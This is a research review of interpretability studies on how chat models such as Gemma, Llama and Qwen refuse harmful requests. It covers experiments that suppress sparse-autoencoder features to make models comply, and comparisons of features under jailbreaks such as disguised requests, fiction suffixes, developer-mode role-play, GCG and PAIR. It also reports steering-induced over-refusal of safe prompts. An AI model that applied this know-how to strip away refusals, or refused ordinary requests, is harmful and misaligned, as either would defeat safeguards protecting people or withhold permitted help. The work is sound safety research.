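The technical paper reports no experiments on refusal, jailbreaks or chain-of-thought faithfulness. Its results cover reconstruction, activation frequency, interpretability scores and the size of attribution graphs. McDougall and colleagues list open problems that the suite may help with, including which mechanisms make jailbreaks succeed or fail, what a model is doing when it uses a chain of thought, and what changes when the chain of thought is unfaithful. They also ask whether SAEs can verify that a model reasons faithfully, and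 how SAEs compare with simple baselines on practical tasks.

Lieberum and colleagues had already listed some of these questions in 2024, including how to detect or fix jailbreaks and how to understand chains of thought, and Google DeepMind (2024) hoped Gemma Scope would help others work on both. The list for the Gemma 3 suite is more specific, and the tools are better suited to it, with transcoders for every layer and dictionaries for chat models. But the announcement describes what someone could attempt with the suite, and the release does not contain the experiments needed to establish how Gemma 3 refuses or whether its written reasoning is faithful.

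He, Wang and colleagues used their suite to choose a feature that was active during a refusal, then amplified it in the 4B chat model. The feature clearly influences refusal, but amplifying it also made the model refuse prompts it should have answered. On XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal, refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 69% to 95%, and refusals of safe ones rose from 3% to 52%.

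## Experiments that suppress refusal features

He, Wang and colleagues made Qwen3 refuse by amplifying a feature, but this doesn't show whether the model relies on that feature when it refuses without the intervention. To test this, researchers suppress features while a model processes a harmful request and check whether it still refuses. Most of this work uses Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, small chat models with published SAEs.

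### How to find the features

The most detailed of these studies, by Yeo and colleagues in May 2025, used residual-stream SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Each layer had tens of thousands of features, so they chose which ones to suppress in two steps. First, they computed the refusal direction and kept only the features at each layer whose decoder directions were closest to it. Then they ranked these by attribution patching, which estimates how much each feature affects the first word of the answer, and kept a small set for each prompt.

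Attribution patching normally compares two prompts of similar length, which is awkward for free-form requests. Yeo and colleagues instead compared two runs of each prompt, one with the refusal direction removed. Both steps of their search therefore depend on that direction. The search would probably miss a feature that causes refusals through another mechanism, and they acknowledge that it can only be as good as the direction it starts from.

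The experiment compared the method with each step on its own, using 100 prompts from each of three benchmarks of harmful requests. A classifier judged whether the replies complied, because a check for refusal phrases would count a string of repeated words as compliance.

Selecting features only by their alignment with the refusal direction worked on Llama but failed on Gemma. This version ranked features from all layers together, and Yeo and colleagues suspect that the ranking favoured the layer where they had measured the direction. Features in earlier layers can trigger a refusal without aligning as closely with the direction. The two-step method keeps some candidates from every layer to avoid losing these features.

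Attribution alone did worse because it ranks features highly if they change the odds of "I", the usual start of a refusal, regardless of what else they do. On Gemma, the top features often concerned creativity or programming syntax. Restricting the candidate features before ranking them removes most of these.

A third alternative, choosing the features whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, often damaged the model. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, it cut Gemma's accuracy from 62.2% to 23.2%, while the two-step method left it at 60.1%. A badly damaged model may stop refusing only because it has stopped working. The two-step method did more damage to Llama, whose accuracy on a science benchmark fell from 81.7% to 77.6%.

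Yeo and colleagues chose the features on the same prompts they used to test them. They did this deliberately to find out whether a small set of features causes a given refusal, which this design can show. But with so many candidates, a search may pick up features that matter only for one prompt's wording. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well suppressing these features would work on new requests. The comparison between search methods is less affected, since every method had the same advantage.

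The choice of SAEs also limited the search for refusal features, because both sets were trained on base models. When Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned some of the Gemma SAEs on chat data, the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and its reconstruction rose from 0.86 to 0.98, so the original SAEs had lost part of the refusal signal.

### Separating harm from refusal

Yeo and colleagues tested whether the models represent harm and refusal separately. They found a feature set for each of seven categories of harmful request, including fraud and physical harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in all seven sets. They then suppressed either these shared features or the remaining, more category-specific ones, while holding the other group at its original values.

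Suppressing the shared features increased compliance in every category, and did so more than suppressing the specific features that the search had chosen for that category. In Llama, suppressing the specific features had little effect. Yeo and colleagues concluded that the shared features are refusal features and the specific ones are harm features.

These names are based on how widely each feature is shared, but some features outside the shared group also appeared in several categories, with labels such as "violence", "legal terminology" and "consequences". Yeo and colleagues suggest that a model may go through intermediate stages, from harm to legality and consequences, before it refuses.

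They next tested whether harm features influence refusal features. They suppressed the harm features and measured the activity of the refusal features on the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt, where refusal features are most active:

$$\text{suppression rate} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}.$$

Here $A$ is the activity of the refusal features, so a rate of 0.5 means they lost half their activity. As a control, the researchers suppressed a random set of features 100 times larger than the set of harm features.

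| Model | Suppression rate, harm features | Suppression rate, random features | Drop in probability of "I", harm features | Drop in probability of "I", random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The control with random features makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of the model would have had the same effect. In Gemma, the random features affected refusal features about a tenth as much as the targeted features did. In Llama, they had more than a third of the effect, so a fair part of the drop there may come from disturbing the model in general, although the random features hardly changed the first word of the answer.

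The size of the random set makes this control look stronger than it is. The intervention multiplies a feature's strength by a constant, so it has no effect on inactive features, and in dictionaries like these only about one feature in a thousand is active on a given token. If the researchers drew 1,000 random features from the whole dictionary, only about one would be active on each token. Random features that were active on the prompt would have made a stricter comparison.

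Suppressing harm features could also weaken refusal features because the harm features point partly along the refusal direction, and random control sets cannot rule this out. The harm features came from a pool already selected for similarity to that direction. Their average cosine similarity to it was 0.19, compared with 0.23 for the refusal features and typically about 0.02 for two random directions in a space of this size. Suppressing harm features therefore removes a little of the refusal direction. The residual stream carries that change forward, so refusal features at later layers would weaken even if the model never computed refusal from harm. A control set equally aligned with the refusal direction but unrelated to harm could separate the two explanations.

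The earlier experiment by Yeo and colleagues suggests that harm features in Llama affect the output mainly through refusal features. Suppressing the harm features halved the activity of the refusal features, but barely changed Llama's behaviour when the researchers held the refusal features at their original values. In Gemma, suppressing the harm features still had some effect with the refusal features held fixed, so part of that effect may bypass them.

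### Features upstream of the refusal direction

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, also looked for what leads to a refusal, but started from the refusal direction and worked backwards. Their measure $R$ is the component of the activation along the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. They computed its gradient with respect to the activation $x$ at a much earlier layer and compared it with each SAE feature there:

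$$RG_i = d_i \cdot \nabla_x R,$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction. A large positive value means that adding a little of feature $i$ should increase $R$.

The experiment used three requests that Gemma 2 2B normally answers: how to hug a person, how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and how to get a client to pay for a service. The top features included one for sexual content for the first request, one for infectious disease for the second, and one for scams for the third. Adding any of these features to the prompt tokens made the model refuse, for reasons that matched the feature. With the infectious-disease feature, for example, it cited the risk of creating a dangerous pathogen. For the hugging request, the features that pointed most strongly away from refusal concerned greetings and farewells.

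The researchers intervened only on the prompt tokens, not while the model wrote its answer. Since the stated reason still matched the feature, the altered interpretation of the request must have carried through to the text. Random features also had a smaller effect on $R$.

However, this is evidence only about what can cause a refusal when added. The formula leaves out how strongly a feature activates on the prompt, so it can select inactive features, and Lee, Breck and Arditi did not test suppressing the features. They also wrote the three prompts to be close to the border between compliance and refusal. In the discussion below the post, they called the prompts "very cherry-picked" and said that the method does not give very interpretable features for requests further from the border.

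### Redundant features

A component that can cause refusals may not be necessary for them. In early experiments on Llama 2 7B Chat, Arditi found a set of attention heads that could induce refusal. Ablating those heads, or replacing their outputs with outputs from a harmless prompt, did not weaken refusal, so other pathways were evidently enough to produce it.

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, looked for sets of SAE features whose ablation makes a model comply with harmful prompts. For each of 861 prompts, they started with features aligned with the refusal direction, added more until ablation made the model comply, and then pruned those that seemed to contribute little. Ablating the remaining features produced compliance on 70% of the prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and 33% in Gemma 2 2B. As a stricter control than that of Yeo and colleagues, they ablated the same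 number of random features, all active on the prompt. This produced compliance on no prompts in Llama and five in Gemma.

Across all prompts, the search used 110 different features in Llama but 2,538 in Gemma. The Gemma figure is hard to reconcile with a compact mechanism of seven shared features, although building a separate set for every prompt also collects more features that matter for only one prompt.

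Many of the selected features were inactive on the prompts, including 77 of the 110 in Llama and 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma. The search probably selected some of these by accident, because it accepted or rejected features in groups. But when Prakash and colleagues left the inactive features out of the ablation, the number of successful prompts fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Setting an inactive feature to zero can make a difference only if it would otherwise have switched on. They therefore infer that ablating the active features switches on others that help preserve the refusal, a kind of compensation known as the *hydra effect*.

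It is doubtful that these features are a backup system for recognising harm. In Llama, 74% of them became active at special formatting tokens after the ablation, and almost all of those did so at the marker that opens the text. Information in this type of model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so features active at the opening marker can't be detecting anything about the request. Yeo and colleagues excluded that token from their analysis for this reason and because its activations are abnormally large. Information from the marker can still reach later tokens, so features active there can influence refusal. When Prakash and colleagues amplified such features at Gemma's opening marker, the model called meditation potentially harmful and, at higher strengths, refused to discuss it.

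Prakash and colleagues also looked for features that act in combination. They trained a *factorization machine*, a model that assigns weights to single features and to pairs, to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts:

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} (v_i \cdot v_j)\,x_i x_j,$$

where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ a short learned vector. The last sum lets two features together count for more or less than they would separately. The researchers then added the features whose vectors were most similar to those already found.

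In Llama, ablating only these additional features produced compliance on 330 of 372 prompts. Ablating either set of features could therefore stop a refusal, although the sets are not independent, since ablating the second also greatly weakened the first. In Gemma, ablating the additional features alone produced compliance on only eight prompts.

Features chosen by a linear probe worked on only 101 Llama prompts, which Prakash and colleagues take as evidence that refusal features interact non-linearly. But they chose the factorization machine's features for similarity to features already known to matter, and the probe's features by weight alone, so the factorization machine might have done better even without any interactions.

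### Different kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues had found that refusals of different kinds have different directions but respond similarly to steering. In February 2026 they used SAE features to explain why. To find the features for each of their eleven categories, they scored each feature by how much more often it was active on refused harmful prompts than on harmless prompts the model had answered:

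$$\Delta = P(\text{active} \mid \text{harmful, refused}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{harmless, answered}).$$

If a feature is active on 45 of 50 refused prompts and 10 of 50 answered ones, its score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The score doesn't account for how strongly the feature is active. Activity is also measured only at the last token before the answer, when the refusal may already be determined.

Joad and colleagues compared the top features across categories and found that a small set recurs in many categories, while many others are specific to one or a few. The more specific features include ones for legal disclaimers and for short statements of not understanding. Steering with an average of the top features increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, while random features had a much weaker effect. The researchers also rebuilt the category directions from these features, with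 cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97. On this account, the directions look different but have similar effects because they are different mixtures of a partly shared set of features.

This "core" resembles the shared features that Yeo and colleagues found, but it may not contain the same kind of feature. Several of its members have labels such as "harmful requests" or "prohibited content", which would fit harm features at least as well. The score cannot settle the matter, because it combines two differences:

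| Prompt and response | Feature that tracks harm | Feature that tracks refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | Active | Active |
| Harmful, answered | Active | Inactive |
| Harmless, refused | Inactive | Active |
| Harmless, answered | Inactive | Inactive |

Joad and colleagues used only the first and last rows, on which both features score a perfect 1. They left out the middle rows to avoid cases where the model had behaved abnormally, but those are the cases that would distinguish harm from refusal.

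If some features are specific to one kind of refusal, suppressing them should leave other kinds intact. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested this in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using one set of features for harmful requests and another for questions about the model itself, such as requests for its hidden instructions. The model initially refused every prompt of both kinds. Ablating the first set reduced refusals of harmful requests to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Ablating the second set reduced refusals of questions about the model to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Ablating random features did not change either refusal rate.

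The separation is striking, but each test used only 10 to 20 prompts, and the second result partly reflects a change in how refusals were worded. On questions about the tested model, formal refusals fell from 65% to 40% of answers and evasive answers rose from 35% to 50%, as judged by another language model, so the tested model had mostly changed how it declined. A further experiment supports this reading, because adding the harmful-request direction when the model was asked about itself quadrupled the vocabulary about danger and illegality in its refusals, but it kept refusing.

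### The opening word

Most attribution studies of refusal measure the probability of the refusal's first word. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examines how much that word determines in a different setting, where a model is asked factual questions it cannot answer and either admits ignorance or gives a confident wrong answer. None of the questions are harmful, and Kazei describes any overlap with the safety-related refusal direction as untested.

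The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B and a dictionary from Qwen-Scope. When the model admitted ignorance, it nearly always began with a phrase about its knowledge cutoff that started with "As". Several features were active during these admissions, including features for hedging, official language and apology, but only one promoted "As". Kazei took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and pushed the activation along that feature's direction just before the answer. A large enough push made a refusal opening the most likely first word on all 30.

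Only about a third of the answers then became admissions of ignorance. In the others, the model began cautiously but went on to answer the question. Forcing it to begin with the same words, without changing any activation, produced about the same proportion of admissions. The feature therefore seems to work almost entirely through the word it promotes, after which the model continues the text as it normally would.

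By contrast, pushing the activation along the apology feature's direction never made the model apologise. The feature was active on 97% of the refusals, so a search based on activity would still rank it highly.

If harm refusals work in a similar way, we can infer little about the rest of the answer from a change in the probability of "I". This objection does not apply to Yeo and colleagues' tests of whether suppression led to compliance, because they judged complete answers. However, their experiment on the link from harm to refusal used only feature activity and the probability of "I". It shows that harm features affect the start of a refusal, which is weaker evidence about whether the model would go on to comply.

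### One direction, several directions or a chain

Researchers have attributed refusal to one direction, to several directions, and to a causal chain from harm to refusal. These accounts can all be true of the same model. Suppose that a model refuses whenever the component of its activation along one direction exceeds 2, and that three features, all triggered by an earlier harm feature, contribute 1.5 each, for a total of 4.5. Removing the direction brings the total to zero and stops the refusal, so this experiment would find a single direction. Ablating any one of the three features leaves 3, and the model still refuses, but ablating two leaves 1.5, and it complies. This experiment would find redundant features. Ablating the harm feature switches off all three and stops the refusal, so a third experiment would find a causal chain.

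Arditi and colleagues' result is compatible with many features contributing to one signal. Some refusals survived when Joad and colleagues removed a safety-related direction, which conflicts with the stronger claim that one direction accounts for all refusal. They also removed one direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories, which stopped between 69.5% and 87.1% of refusals in their three models. Directions from single categories generally stopped far fewer, and in Gemma none stopped more than 14.1%. This suggests that the categories share a substantial component that no single category captures well.

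It is harder to say whether there are several independent mechanisms. Khindkar and Povarova argue for two, partly because ablating their two feature sets had different effects at different depths in the model. But ablation could also have selective effects if separate features recognised different kinds of request and fed a shared refusal mechanism. At a late layer, ablating the harmful-request features also weakened refusals of questions about the model, as expected if the two routes converge. There were too few prompts to distinguish between these possibilities by comparing depths.

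The chain from harm features to refusal features has the best direct evidence, because Yeo and colleagues intervened on harm features and measured refusal features. A reverse test, suppressing refusal features, would strengthen the case if, as the chain predicts, earlier harm features stayed intact and the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

In all the suppression experiments, when suppressing a set of features makes a model comply, this shows only that the intervention was sufficient to change the output in that context. The features may not normally produce the refusal on their own, but may be one of several contributions that together exceed a threshold. The intervention may also do more than remove the features. Yeo and colleagues set feature strengths below zero, which subtracts a feature's direction from the activation, whereas Prakash and colleagues set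 them to zero.

Successfully suppressing a feature also does not confirm its label, since a feature can evidently matter for a refusal without having a readable meaning that explains why. One of the features that Yeo and colleagues present as refusal features in Llama has the automatic label "references to advertising and promotional content". Most of the features that Prakash and colleagues found appeared to concern programming or punctuation. They also assigned Llama's features to categories of harm according to the prompts on which the features were active, then asked three people to categorise a sample using the features' labels and strongest example texts. The two methods agreed in only 13.42% of cases.

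## How features differ between successful and failed jailbreaks

In the suppression experiments, researchers weakened refusal features by editing activations. A jailbreak changes only the prompt and might get past a refusal in a different way. To find out which features it affects, researchers compare a model's activations on prompts that obtained a harmful answer with its activations on prompts that it refused. The more careful studies compare versions of the same request, so that differences in subject and severity aren't mistaken for effects of the jailbreak.

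### Disguised requests and their plain versions

Yeo and colleagues used WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset that includes harmful requests paraphrased to look harmless. About 70% of these disguised requests succeeded against each of their models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They had GPT-4o, a commercial language model, rewrite each one to mean the same but be plainly harmful, and kept the pairs in which the model refused the plain version. For each pair they measured how much less active a set of features was on the disguised version:

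$$\text{fall} = \frac{A_{\text{plain}} - A_{\text{disguised}}}{A_{\text{plain}}}.$$

The refusal features were the small set that their earlier search had found in every category of harm, and the harm features were the other features it selected for each prompt. They made the same comparison for disguised requests that failed, where the model refused both versions.

| Model | Refusal features, successful | Refusal features, failed | Harm features, successful | Harm features, failed |
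|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

In both models, refusal features lost about four times as much activity when the jailbreak succeeded as when it failed. Llama's harm features lost only 10% of their activity even on successful jailbreaks, so the model apparently still detected most of what made the request harmful but did not refuse. Gemma's harm features lost about half their activity, which suggests that disguising the request also weakened the model's detection of harm.

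The failed jailbreaks are a useful control because they were also disguised and reworded. In Gemma, harm features fell by 0.30 when the jailbreak failed and by 0.49 when it succeeded. Most of the drop in successful jailbreaks may therefore occur with any disguise, whether or not it works.

Gemma's harm result is hard to interpret for another reason. Yeo and colleagues found that the large difference came mainly from the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt, where refusal features are most active. They suggest that harm features may influence refusal directly there. But their harm set contains every selected feature outside the group shared by all seven categories, so a refusal feature found in only six would count as a harm feature and could produce the same result.

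### Weaknesses of the pairing

Yeo and colleagues point out that disguised versions of a harmful request often replace the verbs that reveal the harm, and that SAE features tend to respond to particular words. A harm feature may therefore activate less strongly because the words that usually trigger it are missing, even if the model has understood the request.

The plain version may also ask for something more harmful than the original. GPT-4o was instructed to keep the meaning but make the request clearly harmful, so that a model would not follow it. In one published pair, the original asks for a tool that creates several social-media profiles and collects videos for data analysis. The plain version calls the data collection "unauthorized" and the tool "illicit". Refusal features were 91% less active on the original, but some of that difference may be appropriate, since the original does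 not say that anything is unauthorized.

The filter also removed most of the pairs, because Gemma refused only 38% of the plain versions and Llama 42%. Dropping the rest makes sense, since a disguise cannot explain why a model answers a request it would have answered anyway. But the results then describe only a minority of requests, probably those whose plain versions activate refusal features most strongly.

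Filtering by outcome means that the model refused one version and answered the other in every successful pair, and refused both in every failed pair. Any feature that tracks whether the model is going to refuse would therefore show the pattern in the table, even one that doesn't influence the decision.

The measurements come from the prompt, before the model writes anything, so the compliant answer cannot have caused the fall. But an earlier part of the network may already have determined whether the model refuses, with the refusal features merely reflecting the result. The suppression experiments are evidence against this, since turning these features down makes the models comply. However, they pushed feature strengths below zero, a fall of more than 1 on this scale, so they do not show that a fall of 0.40 would be enough in Llama. A more direct test would restore the refusal features on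 a disguised prompt to their values on the plain one and check whether the model then refuses.

### Attacks that leave the request unchanged

In a second experiment, Yeo and colleagues avoided the rewording problem by leaving each harmful request unchanged and adding an adversarial suffix, a passage that presents the request as fiction or satire. In Assogba and colleagues' terms, this is a wrapper attack, while the WildJailbreak disguises are rewriting attacks.

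The full suffix reduced the activity of refusal features by 0.72 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama. These figures are close to those for successful disguises, so rewording is unlikely to be the main reason for the fall. But Yeo and colleagues did not separate suffixes that worked from suffixes that failed, so this experiment is weaker evidence about what distinguishes the two.

They also added the suffix one token at a time and measured at each step how much further suppressing the harm features lowered the activity of the refusal features. In an example from Gemma, a single framing word caused a large fall, after which suppressing the harm features made little difference. They infer that such words affect refusal features much as suppressing harm features does. A simpler explanation may be that refusal features that are already nearly inactive have little activity left to lose. In Llama, the words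 with the largest effects were harder to interpret.

### Restoring a refusal with a few changes

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, start from a successful jailbreak and search for the fewest changes to its activations that make the model refuse. Their method, LOCA, needs a request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It first matches each token of the jailbreak to a token of the original request, repeating or skipping tokens of the original where the lengths differ. At a chosen layer, it then considers every token and every SAE feature direction, and uses a form of attribution patching to estimate the effect of replacing the jailbreak's component along that direction with the original's. It picks the change that should bring the model's first-word probabilities closest to those for the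 refused request. For a jailbreak activation $h_i$ at token $i$, the matched activation $h_i^{\text{orig}}$ from the original request and a direction $v$ of length 1, LOCA makes the change by setting

$$h_i' = h_i + \left((h_i^{\text{orig}} - h_i) \cdot v\right) v,$$

which leaves the rest of the activation alone. It then recalculates all the estimates and repeats, up to 20 times in the main tests.

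Recalculating helps because one change can make another unnecessary. For comparison, Kumar and Ahuja adapted the search methods of Yeo and colleagues and of Lee, Breck and Arditi, which average over tokens and choose all their features at once. The adapted methods often failed to restore a refusal within 20 changes.

LOCA usually needed far fewer changes. In Llama 3.1 8B, it needed six to eight on average at early layers. It averaged about nine in Gemma 3 27B, ten in Qwen3 8B and twelve in Gemma 2 2B, but these averages are for deeper layers because LOCA often failed at the earliest layers of these models. In Llama's early layers, the changes were mostly at the words of the request. By the middle layers, they shifted towards punctuation and the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt.

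In these figures, an answer counts as a refusal based only on whether its first word matches that of the original refusal. LOCA also restored refusals better than the other methods when a classifier assessed complete answers for 50 Llama jailbreaks. But in about 10% of eligible pairs for Llama and 5.5% for Gemma 2, the refusal and the jailbroken answer begin with the same word. This leaves LOCA almost nothing to correct, even though only the jailbroken answer is harmful.

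Kumar and Ahuja developed the method because they expect explanations to differ between attacks and between subjects. But they analyse only one jailbreak in detail and do not compare explanations systematically, so it is still unclear how much explanations vary from prompt to prompt.

Kumar and Ahuja's example is a role-play attack that tells Llama it is operating in a special developer mode. Two changes at layer 11 restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature that is active after harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that is active after requests for computer code. They conclude that the attack suppressed a refusal concept and made the request resemble a harmless programming task.

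At layer 3, restoring the refusal took five changes, and the explanation was much less clear. One change weakened a feature for newsletters and website cookies. The last strengthened a feature for harmless questions, which should make a refusal less likely, and Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they have misinterpreted this feature. The same jailbreak therefore has quite different explanations at the two layers.

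The smallest set of feature changes that restores refusal may not include everything the jailbreak changed. Suppose five features each contribute 1 towards refusal, the model refuses at a total of 3 or more, and a jailbreak switches all five off. Restoring any three brings the refusal back, so there are ten equally small explanations, and each leaves out two of the features the jailbreak suppressed.

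LOCA worked about as well when Kumar and Ahuja matched the words of the two prompts at random. They suggest that most words of a harmful request may carry a similar safety signal by that point. If so, restoring the refusal with a change at a particular word shows that adding the signal there is enough, but not that the jailbreak had altered that word's meaning.

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) points out that searches limited to features active on the jailbreak prompt miss safety features that the jailbreak has switched off. LOCA can find these features because it considers every direction in the dictionary and takes the replacement values from the refused request.

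### One mechanism or several

Every successful jailbreak ends in compliance, so something close to the output must always change. Averages over many prompts cannot show whether jailbreaks all cause this change in the same way. For example, Gemma's average fall of 0.49 in harm features could mean that the features fell by about half on every prompt, or that they fell almost completely on half the prompts and barely at all on the rest.

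#### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) looked for a common signal without using sparse features. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and also tried the requests unaltered, for a total of 10,800 attempts. For each of five chat models, they trained probes on the activation at the prompt's last token to predict whether an attempt would succeed.

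Linear probes were right 77% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, on attack types they had seen in training, and small neural networks were right 75% to 87% of the time. Kirch and colleagues then held out one attack type at a time. The average accuracy of linear probes dropped to between 41% and 64% in four of the models, where guessing would give about 50%. It was 79% in the fifth, Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning. Non-linear probes did not transfer reliably either. The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit different features, but accept that a universal feature might exist in a form their probes could not detect.

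The poor transfer is limited evidence for separate mechanisms, because a probe can do well on familiar attacks just by detecting the attack type. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the median attack succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%, so attack type alone helps predict success. A probe that relied on it would fail on a new attack even if all attacks worked in the same way.

Some of the low accuracy scores may also come from a badly placed threshold, even where the probe still tended to rank successful attempts above failed ones. The held-out tests appear to include all 300 attempts with a given attack, and in Gemma 7B even the best attack succeeded on only 35% of them. A probe that always predicted success would then score 35% or less.

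Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to steer five models on 100 plain harmful requests. Without steering, the models complied with 21% of these on average. Steering with non-linear probes raised this to 41% or lowered it to 4.8%, while linear probes raised it to 27.8% or lowered it to 15.2%. They take the larger effects as evidence that the relevant features are non-linear. But the non-linear method also recalculates its change for each activation in several steps, while the linear method adds the same vector everywhere. This could make the non-linear method more effective even if the features were linear. In a further test at an early layer, with looser limits on damage to the model, linear probes raised compliance slightly more than the small neural networks did.

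#### Refusal and affirmation heads

In *JailbreakScope*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper, He, Wang and colleagues (not the team behind the Qwen3 dictionaries) tested seven jailbreak strategies on five Llama and Vicuna models. They concluded that all seven weaken components that promote refusal and strengthen components that promote agreement.

For each attention head, the researchers measured how much its output favoured a refusing word over an agreeing one. In Llama 2 7B, one head favoured refusal most strongly and another most strongly favoured agreement, which they call affirmation. The most important heads were in the same places in Vicuna 1.5 7B, a related instruction-tuned model. The table shows how active these heads were under each attack. A value of 1 is normal activity, measured on plain harmful requests for the refusal head and on harmless requests for the affirmation head.

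| Prompt | Llama 2 7B, refusal head | Llama 2 7B, affirmation head | Vicuna 1.5 7B, refusal head | Vicuna 1.5 7B, affirmation head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| GCG (gradient-based) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| PAIR (multi-agent) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| AutoDAN (evolutionary) | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| GPTFuzz (evolutionary) | 0.28 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
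| ReNeLLM (rule-based) | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| CodeChameleon (rule-based) | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DeepInception (demonstration-based) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The pattern in these numbers varies with the attack and the model. In Llama 2 7B, GCG and PAIR left the refusal head at full strength and strongly activated the affirmation head. The two evolutionary attacks weakened the refusal head but barely affected the affirmation head. Both rule-based attacks more than halved the activity of Llama's refusal head, but not of Vicuna's.

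He et al. also report that the more an attack shifted these heads, the more likely a separate probe was to classify the prompt as safe, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 across the five models. The two measurements are consistent, but this is weak evidence for a shared mechanism. The heads write to the residual stream that the probe reads in later layers, so we would expect some correlation however the attacks work.

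#### Harm and refusal under different attacks

Studies that measure harm and refusal separately give better evidence that jailbreaks work in different ways. *HARC* (2026) measured each along its own direction and compared three attacks. A role-play attack weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request, made the request register as harmless but left the refusal signal active. An attack that presents the request as a coding task weakened both signals. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, similarly found that persuasion could sometimes make a harmful request register as harmless, whereas other methods mostly suppressed refusal.

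The two accounts of PAIR agree about refusal in Llama 2 7B but seem to disagree about harm. He and colleagues' probe classified PAIR prompts as harmful in the final layers, while *HARC* reports a harm signal below zero. Differences in the models or the measurements may explain this. Two of the three kinds of probe that He and colleagues trained had directions corresponding to words such as "Sure" and "Sorry", so their measure of harm probably also partly measures refusal.

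Llama's result in the WildJailbreak comparison resembles the role-play pattern, and Gemma's resembles the coding pattern. But Yeo and colleagues drew the disguised requests for both models from the same dataset, so the type of attack is unlikely to explain the whole difference, and the models or the dictionaries used to study them probably matter too. On present evidence, jailbreaks resemble each other more clearly in their final effect than in how they produce it, and how they produce it seems to depend on both the attack and the model.

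Some jailbreaks also succeed without removing the refusal signal from the prompt. He and colleagues describe answers that open with a refusal and then comply anyway. In an AutoDAN example, the refusal head was strongly active for the first few words and then faded. *HARC* found that in its role-play and PAIR attacks, harm and refusal signals instead became strong while the model was writing its answer, apparently too late to prevent compliance. The comparisons by Yeo and colleagues and by Kirch and colleagues stop at the end of the prompt, so they miss both patterns.

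## Tracing one refusal and one jailbreak through a model

Comparing refused and jailbroken prompts shows which features differ, but not what caused the difference. To find the cause, researchers have to follow the computation on a single prompt from the request to the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Most of their case studies concern harmless behaviour, such as how the model plans a rhyme or whether it really computes a cosine it claims to have computed, but they also traced a refusal and a jailbreak.

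### How to build an attribution graph

Circuit tracing examines a substitute for the model, called a *replacement model*. Ameisen and colleagues build it by training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and putting its features in place of the MLPs. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the CLT for their 18-layer research model. Such errors can compound from layer to layer.

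For a particular prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model by adding its reconstruction errors back as constants. Each constant appears in the graph as an *error node*, which has no label and no inputs, so a path traced back to one ends there. The researchers also fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on every earlier one) and the normalisation factors at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the model's output matches the original's, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the output.

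With attention and normalisation fixed, the only nonlinear steps left are the thresholds at which features switch on. The contribution of an earlier feature $s$ to a later feature $t$, called an *edge*, is then

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of the earlier feature. The sum covers every layer it writes to before the later feature reads the residual stream. The matrix $J$ describes how a vector written at one layer and token reaches another, either directly along the residual stream or through attention heads. If the two features are on the same token and no attention head connects them, the expression reduces to the product of decoder and encoder vectors that Dunefsky and colleagues used for ordinary transcoders.

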